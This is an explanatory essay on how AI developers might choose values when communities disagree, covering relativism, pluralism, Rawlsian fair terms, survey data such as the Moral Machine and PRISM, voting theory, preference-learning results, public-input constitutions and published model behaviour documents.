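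A developer who wanted to know what the congregation thinks would probably hear from its minister and elders. He would be less likely to hear from a woman who moved away from her frail parents and stopped attending, or from a teenager who disagrees but lives in her father's house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may be prudent for people with little power to accept an agreement that a few powerful members want, but that their acceptance doesn't obviously give the agreement moral authority. If the teenager tells a researcher that daughters should stay, she may only be keeping the peace at home.

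An outsider may make the opposite mistake and assume that any daughter who believes in a duty to stay has given in to pressure, although she may have thought about it more carefully than he has. The developer can reduce both errors by asking people privately and including people who have left, but must still decide whether the relevant group is the congregation, the denomination or the country. According to the encyclopedia, there is no objective way to divide people into the groups whose values count.

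### From disagreement to relativism

Some people take such conflicts as evidence for moral relativism. One can put the usual argument for it like this:

1. Communities disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. Many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well.
3. If neither side has made a mistake, neither side's standard is the correct one for both.
4. Therefore moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group.

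The philosopher Gilbert Harman reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that when people tell someone she ought to do something, they imply that she has reasons which would motivate her to do it. He thinks people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave, and different groups have made different agreements. So the congregation can properly tell the daughter that she ought to stay if she is a party to its agreement, but it can't properly say this to a stranger who never joined. Many philosophers reject Harman's starting point because a swindler who doesn't want to repay his victims, and has never agreed to anything, still seems to have a duty to repay them.

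Enoch defends moral realism, meaning that there are objective moral truths that don't reduce to facts about nature or society. He sets relativism aside as a separate subject, but his replies bear on the argument above. He objects that disagreement alone proves nothing. Many ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible and people now think it is wrong, but the Greeks may have been mistaken. The relativist must also claim that neither side is mistaken, which a realist has no reason to grant.

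A more careful opponent of realism argues that relativism, or something like it, best explains why people disagree so much about morality. Enoch replies that there are plenty of other explanations. Moral questions are complicated, people reason badly, and they fail to imagine what life is like for others. Above all, they tend to believe what suits them. His example is the view of Peter Singer and Peter Unger that people in rich countries should give away almost everything they own to relieve famine. Even if that view is correct, it is unsurprising that most people reject it, because accepting it would mean giving up their savings or their good opinion of themselves. Enoch also says that, given their interests, it would be strange if the American South had opposed slavery and the North had defended it. Self-interest also explains why people disagree less about mathematics, where they usually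 have less to lose.

Self-interest explains the slaveholder's beliefs very well. It is a weaker explanation of a young woman's belief that she herself ought to give up a career for her parents, since that belief asks her to sacrifice a great deal. Enoch could answer that other people's interests influence her too, and he lists manipulation among the causes of moral error, but someone would have to show that this had happened in her case. Enoch also admits that better information would not remove every moral disagreement, and that his explanations are only sketches. His reply shows that disagreement doesn't establish relativism, but it leaves open whether either family is right about the daughter.

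Relativism isn't the only alternative to realism. Someone convinced that a disagreement has no rational solution could conclude that nobody knows the answer, or that moral judgments are neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that some philosophers use disagreement as evidence for realism, because people who argue about abortion usually feel that they are arguing about something, unlike people who prefer different flavours of ice cream.

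Relativism about moral truth doesn't require tolerance, though many people find it attractive because it sounds tolerant. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) treats the view that one shouldn't judge or interfere with people who have a different morality as a separate doctrine, normative relativism. If a community's standards require it to convert its neighbours by force, relativism about moral truth gives it no reason to stop. A realist, however, can think that tolerance is objectively required.

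Relativism would also be little help to the chatbot's developer. He would need to know which group's standards apply to the daughter, and she belongs to at least two groups that disagree.

### Berlin's pluralism and Rawls's fair terms

A developer can reject relativism without concluding that one of the families is wrong. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, a value pluralist, stressed that some conflicts between genuine values can't be resolved without losing something valuable. He distinguished this from relativism, which he compared to one person liking coffee and another liking champagne. On Berlin's view, loyalty to parents is a real good even for people who don't rank it highly, and they can understand why others do.

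Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that pluralism recognises values as culturally relative, but this confuses pluralism with relativism. A relativist thinks that whether loyalty has a claim on the daughter depends on her group's standards, while a pluralist thinks it has a claim on her wherever she lives, and that she will have something to regret whatever she does. A pluralist can also say that some practices, such as torturing people for fun, serve no genuine value. A pluralist developer would have the chatbot tell her what she would lose with each choice, without promising that any of them avoids loss.

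Berlin explains why the conflict persists, but he doesn't provide a rule that both families can live under. John Rawls tried to provide one for citizens of a democracy. He thought that free people who reason in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. Enoch notes that Rawls explicitly denied that such disagreement leads to scepticism or relativism. Rawls looked for fair terms of cooperation that people could accept from within their different moral views, without settling who is right. A Catholic and an atheist may both support freedom of worship, the Catholic because he thinks forced faith is worthless and the atheist because he wants to be left alone.

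The chatbot's developer could look for similar terms. Both families can probably accept that the chatbot should report the evidence about home care accurately, not hide the parents' side, and leave the decision to the daughter. However, Rawls was writing about people who share courts and elections and can change their common rules, while the users of a chatbot may share only a product. Rawls also restricted his terms to people willing to deal fairly with others. A father who thinks his daughter's wishes count for nothing will object to the chatbot even asking what she wants, so terms can be fair without being neutral between all communities.

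### What people want from driverless cars

Most evidence about how far people disagree over machines concerns their preferences. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a website to collect 39.61 million decisions about driverless cars from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The dilemmas came in sessions of thirteen and varied nine factors, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

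The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so visitors spared the younger group in about three out of four such dilemmas. Among the nearly half a million visitors who also answered questions about themselves, age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made only small differences to these preferences and did not reverse any of them.

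Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster was mainly Latin America and places with some French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

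These are mostly conflicts over weight. The design made it hard to find any other kind, because visitors had to pick one group and couldn't answer that the car should choose at random or that nobody can compare lives in this way. They also knew exactly who would die, information a real car would not have.

The experiment's public website scores each country's preferences relative to those of other countries, so a score of zero doesn't mean that people there have no preference. Each score is (a − min)/(max − min), where a is the strength of the preference in that country and min and max are the weakest and strongest among 117 countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes scores for four countries from this website. On sparing more people rather than fewer, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score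 places it at the weak end of the range, but doesn't show that Japanese people don't care how many die. If the larger group's chance of survival were 30 percentage points higher than the smaller group's in the weakest country and 60 points higher in the strongest, the weakest country would score zero although its people clearly prefer to save more lives. A developer who treated the score as an instruction would build a car for Japan that ignored how many people it could save, and the score is no evidence that anyone there wants such a car.

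Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors chose to take part and may be more representative of internet-connected people interested in driverless cars than of their countries' populations. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. However, the differences between countries correspond fairly well to cultural differences that other surveys had already found, which supports the data.

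Even a perfect sample wouldn't show how cars ought to behave. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the experiment, the preference for sparing the young. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that people may base their choices on personal desires or prejudices. Awad and colleagues don't ask policymakers to obey the public, but they warn that a government that refuses to give children priority will have to explain itself when a car kills a child.

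### What people want from chatbots

Chatbots raise more varied questions than failing brakes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they wanted from language models, then had them talk to some. Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, all from late 2023.

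Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely. So people disagreed about whether a chatbot should share their values, as well as about the values themselves.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and the topic of conversation. One model rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, and another fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. In the sample meant to represent the United States, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people would still have preferred another model. When 100 white Americans chose the model,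 their choice suited the population as a whole fairly well but was worse for people who weren't white.

All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the sample probably misses some of the world's disagreement. Some of the disagreement in the ratings may also have little to do with values. Participants gave lower ratings to models that refused to answer and higher ratings to longer replies. Someone who dislikes an answer about abortion may be objecting to its politics or just to its tone.

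Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tried to isolate values by writing answers that expressed different ones. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four possible answers in the local language. For instance, a reply to someone grieving could mention the support of faith or say only that healing takes time. Zhang and colleagues scored people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

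In every country the typical person was near the middle of both scales, but many people were far from the middle in each direction. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each person answered only about seven questions on each scale (if the questions were divided evenly), and random choices would also have produced a spread. But if the results are even roughly right, a developer who knows only that someone is Indian or Italian can't infer what that person wants.

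The models were much more alike than the people. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 language models and found that, in English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the side of secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of the people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. The comparison isn't exact, because people chose between prepared answers, while the models wrote their own answers, which another model then classified. The models also leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. But measurement error is unlikely to explain a bias shared by 21 models from many developers.

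### The argument from scale

These results give some support to an argument that AI makes the conflict between communities a new kind of moral problem. It runs as follows:

1. Communities can live by different rules because each one's rules apply only to its own members.
2. A widely used AI model applies one set of defaults to members of all these communities.
3. No set of defaults suits everyone.
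4. Therefore somebody must choose for everyone, which ordinary ethics has never had to deal with.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues report in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and that Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion.

Communities have only ever been partly able to live separately by their own rules. People marry into other communities, emigrate, trade and quarrel over rivers. Dissenters also have to live under rules they reject, which are sometimes enforced more harshly because their community is small. The daughter's chatbot didn't create the conflict between her profession and her congregation.

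The main objection to the claim about a single set of defaults is that a developer could personalise the chatbot, either by offering different versions or by having it adapt to what each user says. The models seem able to do this. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. When they asked the model for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want communities to customise their systems and many legitimate bodies to oversee them, so that no single institution becomes a "moral chokepoint".

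Adapting the chatbot to its users' values would remove much of the problem but not all of it. If it adapts to countries, it will serve many people badly, because people in the same country want different things. If it adapts to individuals, it needs a default for new users, and many will probably keep that default, since most people never change the settings on their phones. Somebody also has to decide what users may not change. A congregation might ask for a version that tells daughters it is illegal to leave home, and the developer would have to refuse.

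Personalisation is also better at satisfying people separately than at settling disputes between them. Suppose the daughter's chatbot has learned that she values independence, and her father's has learned that he values loyalty. Each gives its user sympathetic advice, but the family still hasn't agreed on who will help him on the stairs.

No set of defaults will please everyone, but some come closer than others. A chatbot that first asks what kind of help the daughter wants imposes less than one that tells her to take the job. Some people will object even to the question, because they think duty has nothing to do with what she wants, but their objection doesn't make the two replies equally partial.

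People also had to make choices for many communities before AI. A satellite channel sends the same drama about a divorce to countries where divorce is ordinary and countries where it is a disgrace, and its editors have to decide how to portray the wife. The comparison is imperfect because everyone can watch the programme and complain about it, while a chatbot answers in private. Nobody can see the pattern in its answers without running tests like those of Zhang and colleagues.

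Human-rights law offers a more useful precedent, because it is meant to apply common standards to communities that disagree. In the 1970s the publisher Richard Handyside brought out an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex. English courts ordered the copies destroyed, although the book was on sale elsewhere in Europe. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this didn't violate his freedom of expression. It found no uniform European idea of morals and left national authorities some room to judge what their societies needed, under its supervision. Even if the court was wrong about the book, its method is useful because it set common limits and allowed different rules within them, as a developer could for a chatbot. But governments had agreed to the court's authority by treaty, whereas a company sets a chatbot's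 limits largely by itself.

Research on aligning AI with human values often doesn't specify whose values it means. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on the subject and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% named no particular group whose values should count. These figures are approximate because the reviewers sometimes disagreed about how to classify a paper. In one of the exceptions, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's hired raters and researchers.

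A user who dislikes one company's choices can normally try a competitor, but this helps less if the competitors have all made similar choices. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman discuss this danger in hiring. An applicant whom one employer's software rejects for an arbitrary reason, such as an unusual CV layout, can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same software, she may be shut out of work altogether. Creel and Hellman argue that the arbitrary decision need not wrong her by itself, but that repeating it across a whole field can, because it denies her important opportunities without good reason.

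A chatbot's advice is different, since the daughter can ignore it and ask her aunt. But if she consults three chatbots, they may all give her the same opinion. This uniformity is the most distinctive thing that shared AI systems add to the old conflicts. It isn't inevitable, because it depends on how developers build the systems, and the familiar value of hearing more than one side explains what is wrong with it. The claim that somebody must choose for everyone therefore exaggerates the problem, which calls for new rules more clearly than for a new moral theory.

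### Three governments and one model

Governments also make different demands about the values AI systems should have. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. The official list of core values includes freedom, equality, democracy, harmony and patriotism. Few governments would reject those words, so the conflict with other countries is largely about what those values require.

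In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy and doesn't directly regulate what companies offer to the public. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order is hardly neutral itself, since it classes one contested set of values as dogma, but people of any party could accept its demand for openness about built-in judgments.

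The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Act is closer to Rawls's approach because it sets conditions for living together and leaves people to decide most questions about how to live. But it still depends on a view of rights that not every community shares.

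A single set of answers couldn't satisfy all three. If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a frank account of the killings would be unacceptable in a public service in China, while an evasive one would fail the American demand for historical accuracy. The European and American rules are easier to reconcile. A developer who, to protect fundamental rights, corrects a model's bias against a group might worry that an American agency would call the correction ideological, but she could document what she did and why.

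A single underlying model could probably serve all three markets if the developer adapted it for each. The Chinese product could have its own further training and filters, the American agencies could receive a version without them, and the European version could come with the assessments that the Act requires. The developer would have to keep the Chinese restrictions out of the shared model, or they might affect the answers given to American officials. This would be legal, but the developer might still be doing something wrong. A student in Beijing who asks about 1989 may want the truth as much as a student in Paris does, and a rule from her government isn't reliable evidence of what she and her neighbours value.

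None of the three governments is likely to be concerned by the daughter's question. Their rules don't cover whether the chatbot should begin with her career or her father's stairs, so the developer still has to choose.

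## Choosing rules for an AI system when people disagree

The developer could try to find out which moral theory is true and build it into the chatbot. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks this is the wrong thing to look for. Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, wants principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. His argument runs roughly as follows:

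1. No moral theory now available is likely to contain the whole truth, because each major candidate either has implications that seem plainly wrong or leaves too much undecided.
2. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone, because reasonable people would still disagree about how to live.
3. Building a single theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it.
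4. People are free and equal, so nobody should impose values on others in this way if there is a fair alternative.
5. Therefore developers should look for a fair way to choose principles.

The premise about lasting disagreement comes from Rawls, and Gabriel extends it from the laws of a state to the behaviour of a machine.

A moral realist may object that it can be right to act on a moral truth that some people will never accept. A court that punishes a man for beating his wife imposes a value on him, even if he sincerely believes that husbands may do this. Gabriel can agree, since he also wants to limit oppressive uses of AI, even where most people support those uses. But he distinguishes oppression from justified enforcement by assuming that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral claim. Bashir observes on his personal website that Gabriel starts from liberal-democratic categories,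 which other traditions may not share. Gabriel's approach, like Rawls's fair terms, therefore isn't neutral, although it asks people to accept much less than a complete moral theory would.

A developer who is unsure which moral theory is true might divide their confidence among several. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment. In the usual version of a moral parliament, each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true. A developer who is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in Kant's ethics would give utilitarianism 60 of 100 seats and Kant's ethics 40, and follow the compromise their delegates reached. Gabriel doubts that this avoids imposing values, because another reasonable person would distribute the seats differently and would need a reason to accept the developer's parliament.

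### Why the user's wishes are not enough

Doing whatever its user wants would be simpler for an AI system, but Gabriel points out that this can mean several things. It could mean following instructions literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. A system could instead follow what users intend, what their behaviour suggests they prefer, or what they would prefer if rational and well informed. However, a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so a daughter who has always heard that careers are for sons may ask for very little. A system could promote its users' interests instead, but stealing is sometimes in a person's interest. Gabriel concludes that a system needs moral principles to combine and limit these aims. For example, it might follow the daughter's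 instructions unless they would harm someone else.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, make a similar criticism of the popular idea that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think it gives too little guidance when a system affects several people. Helping the daughter to leave may harm her father, and the three words don't determine how much his loss should count. They also think it is justified in the wrong way, because developers should be able to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects, including a father who has never used it. They propose aligning AI systems with whatever principles result from fair processes. These principles could vary with the setting, so a chatbot that gives private advice might have different rules from a program that decides which patients a nurse visits first.

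### Where fair principles might come from

Developers could look for fair principles in what people already agree on, and Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate. People support them for different reasons, some because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare, and he cites defences of them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If a congregation wanted a chatbot that helped parents hide their daughter's passport, the developer could refuse because it would violate her human rights. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they don't settle whether a reply should begin with the job or the stairs. A right to health care or education would give developers more guidance on what a chatbot should do, but fewer people accept such rights. Human-rights law is also mainly about what governments owe individuals, so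 someone would have to work out what it requires of a chatbot.

Another possibility is to choose the rules people would agree to if they couldn't favour themselves. Rawls imagined them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects that people in this position would want AI to be safe and to remain under some human control. They might also want it to benefit the worst-off, in case they were among them. Someone who didn't know whether she was the daughter or the father would probably want the chatbot to mention both the career and the stairs.

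*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023) reports five studies that tried a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance with about 2,500 participants. They chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group in a harvesting game, where some members started in better positions than others. Participants who didn't know their own position more often chose a principle that gave priority to the worst-off, and they were more likely to stand by their choice after they learned how it would affect them. It was obvious who was worst off in the game, but in the family it is unclear whether the worst-off person is the father, who may fall, or the daughter, who may lose the work she has wanted for years. The participants also knew their own moral beliefs, which Rawls's veil would have hidden from them.

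Another weakness of an imagined agreement is that nobody has actually agreed to it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between reasoning alone about what is justified and arguing with the people affected, who can object. It describes a proposal for an AI system to anticipate their objections, which it calls a "soft" version of Habermas's idea, but adds that language models still simulate such discussions poorly on contested ethical questions. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, are more hopeful that impartial deliberation can help identify principles and guide an AI system's moral reasoning. But a system that imagines what the father would say may leave out what he cares about most, and he can correct it only if someone asks him.

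### Why adding up opinions does not settle the matter

A developer who does ask people still has to combine their views. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the daughter. Answer A encourages her to take the job. Answer B asks what matters most to her and sets out the drawbacks of each choice. Answer C advises her to stay.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
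| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

(The last 25 raters think that someone who asks for advice should get some, so they put the reply with the question at the bottom.)

Raters prefer answer A to answer B by 65 to 35, B to C by 75 to 25, and C to A by 60 to 40. So whichever answer the developer chooses, most raters would have preferred a different one. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when every voter's own preferences are consistent.

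If the developer counts only first choices, A wins with 40. If he uses a Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85. C can win if the raters first choose between A and B and then compare the winner with C. Each method has some merit. Counting first choices favours an answer that many people like best, while a Borda count favours one that few people rank low.

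The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking can remove the difficulty. Suppose a method has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. It seems reasonable to require that the group rank one option above another if everyone prefers it, and that the group's order of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only methods that satisfy both requirements are dictatorships, where the group's ranking always follows one particular person's. The Borda count breaks the second requirement. If the developer withdraws answer C, A beats B by 65 points to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

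Voting can still be useful. Rankings don't always produce a cycle, and this form of Arrow's theorem wouldn't apply to a method that also measured how strongly people felt. But the developer has to decide which reasonable requirement to give up, and the raters' opinions about the daughter don't determine that choice. He also has to decide who the raters are. If all 100 belonged to the daughter's profession, her parents' congregation would have little reason to accept even a unanimous verdict.

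### What training on ratings does

Developers who train a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers are already using a voting method. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual way of fitting one set of scores to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers as a Borda count does. Their proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn evenly at random. Among the daughter's raters, B beats the other two answers 35% and 75% of the time, an average of 55%. A averages 52.5% and C averages 42.5%, so B ranks first.

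With the scoring formula from the chatbot's training, these percentages give B a score of about 0.13, A about 0.07 and C about −0.20. The scores imply that 52% of raters prefer B to A, when only 35% do. Training would then push the chatbot towards B, and the scores alone would not show that most raters preferred A. The result also depends on how often the developer asks raters to compare each pair. If most comparisons were between A and B, A would have the highest score.

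Siththaranjan and colleagues are particularly worried about information that affects people's ratings but never reaches the model that learns from them. They imagine a chatbot that helps American teenagers apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and lose one point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grants, while each of the others gains 20 points. Mentioning the grants raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons between answers favor leaving them out, so the chatbot learns to do that. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no learning method can always work out from such comparisons which answer has the highest average value. They don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more, because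 catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

People can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If ten of the 40 raters who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B falls to 100 points, C rises to 95 and A wins with 105. If all 40 do it, C wins with 125, the result they wanted least. An organised group that wanted to change a chatbot's answers about abortion would have a reason to misreport, though raters paid by the hour may not.

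Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the scoring model should produce a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary scoring model trained on the mixture ranked the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One of the new models, which ranked answers by the bottom of their ranges, did so for 13% and was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers. Using the bottom of the range works well when one group of raters has noticed a danger. It is less useful for the daughter's question, because some raters will dislike any answer.

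In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much satisfaction users can lose when a developer has only their comparisons to work from. They define a method's distortion as the highest average satisfaction any model could have achieved, divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of two means that users may end up half as satisfied as they could have been. Each user's satisfaction with an answer is a number between 0 and 1. The scoring formula again gives the probability that the user prefers one answer to another, but the gap in satisfaction is now multiplied by a number β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they would be happier with.

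Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. When β is 5, the bound is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the possible satisfaction. The usual method of training on pooled ratings is worse, with a distortion of at least about β. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers also limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, as they normally do. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any existing chatbot is this bad. Average satisfaction is also a utilitarian standard, which a model could meet while treating a small community badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to groups.

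A method called Nash learning achieves the best guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that does at least as well as any other mixture when raters compare the two. For the daughter's 100 raters, with no limit on how far training can move the model, the model would give answer A 50% of the time, C 30% and B only 20%, even though B won the Borda count.

Some philosophers think chance can be fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. It defends putting some randomness into automated decisions. A random choice is plausibly fair when two patients need the same kidney, but the daughter isn't competing with the next user for something only one of them can have. She wants advice that fits her family, and she could reasonably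 complain if a random draw determined whether the chatbot told her to leave.

### Asking the public

Developers have also asked members of the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran a trial with about 1,000 Americans. Participants voted online on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers identified two groups with different patterns of opinion, kept the statements that had broad support in both, and turned them into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on it and another on a constitution written by Anthropic.

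*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The models trained on the two sets of principles did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test that covered nine social categories, such as age and disability. So the trial showed that a company could use outside rules without making its product worse.

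It was less successful at settling disagreements, because the organisers left out statements that divided the two groups. One of these put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, which is close to the question that divides the daughter's advisers. The participants were all Americans, and the company and its partner designed the process and decided how much support a statement needed.

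In August 2025, OpenAI reported a survey of more than 1,000 people from around the world. Participants ranked several possible answers to requests that involved contested values, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and left others as they were. This gave participants some influence over rules already in use, which the earlier trial had not done. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements mattered, so the survey was more like a public consultation than a vote.

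The participants' explanations may be more valuable than their rankings. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) aims to derive an AI system's principles from people's reasons and values as well as their preferences. If the 25 raters who put answer B last said they disliked being asked a question instead of getting help, the developer could write a new answer that asked the daughter one question and then gave her practical advice. Some of those raters might prefer the new answer to C, and no method of counting votes on A, B and C could have produced it.

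Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, warn against confusing a training method with a way of choosing values. Whether values are chosen democratically or by experts depends on who decided what the rules should be, and how. Experts could choose the raters' instructions, even though training on ratings may look democratic because many people take part. The public could also write the constitution used to train a system, a method that may look like rule by experts.

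They also examine whether letting the public decide would produce better rules. One argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Voters who all believe the same preacher or newspaper are also not independent. The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which is a problem for people who want a vote because they doubt that a correct answer exists. Moral experts could also use the theorem to defend a vote among themselves.

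### Several answers, or a different one for each user

The developer might avoid choosing a winner. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, so the daughter would read the arguments for both going and staying. It could answer from a perspective the user requests, such as that of a thoughtful member of her congregation. Or it could give each answer as often as a particular population would, which is useful to a researcher simulating a survey but poorly suited to advising one person.

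Presenting a range of answers suits the daughter, because she has to make the decision and can consider all of them. The developer still has to judge which answers are reasonable, and would presumably leave out a reply telling her that her father deserves to fall. A full range may also be unhelpful to someone who is exhausted and wants to know what to do first.

Adapting to the user works less well when a choice affects someone else. If the daughter asks a chatbot to help her think about moving, her own values can reasonably guide the conversation. If she asks an AI agent to sell her parents' house to pay for the move, understanding her values isn't enough, however accurate that understanding is. The agent would need her parents' consent, or she would need legal authority to act for them.

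Sometimes the people affected have conflicting claims and only one claim can be met. Suppose a city uses an AI system to allocate its last place in a care home. One family thinks the place should go to the person who has waited longest, and another thinks it should go to whoever is in most danger at home. The system can explain both views to both families, but only one person can have the place. The city needs a common rule it can defend to the family that loses, and personalised explanations don't provide one.

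### Two companies' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document about how their models should behave. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political and social questions. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral language and generally not volunteer its opinion on divisive subjects. If asked, it may decline to share its opinion while admitting that it has one. However, it should not pretend that two sides are equally well supported when the evidence clearly favours one.

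The constitution asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, much like unsolved questions in science, and to act in ways that a very wide range of people could accept. It doesn't commit Claude to a moral theory, but it mentions the veil of ignorance as one of the ideals Claude can draw on. This is fairly close to Gabriel's approach, although the constitution allows that there may be a true ethics for Claude to discover.

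OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It tells models to take an objective point of view by default and to have no agenda of their own. On moral questions without a consensus, models should describe the main positions fairly and give the strongest arguments for them. When a question involves a violation of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, they should say that it is wrong rather than present competing positions. Users can still ask a model to argue for one side.

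So the documents recommend similar behaviour on a question such as abortion, but they differ more in how they try to produce it. The Model Spec relies largely on instructions with different levels of authority, illustrated by examples of good and bad answers. The constitution has a few firm prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgment. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a post on an internet forum, suggests that these explanations should help a very capable AI extend its behaviour to situations not covered in its training. This is plausible, since an employee who knows the purpose of a rule can often apply it better. But reasons can also lead a model to an interpretation that the company didn't intend, and an outsider can more easily check whether a model has followed a specific instruction.

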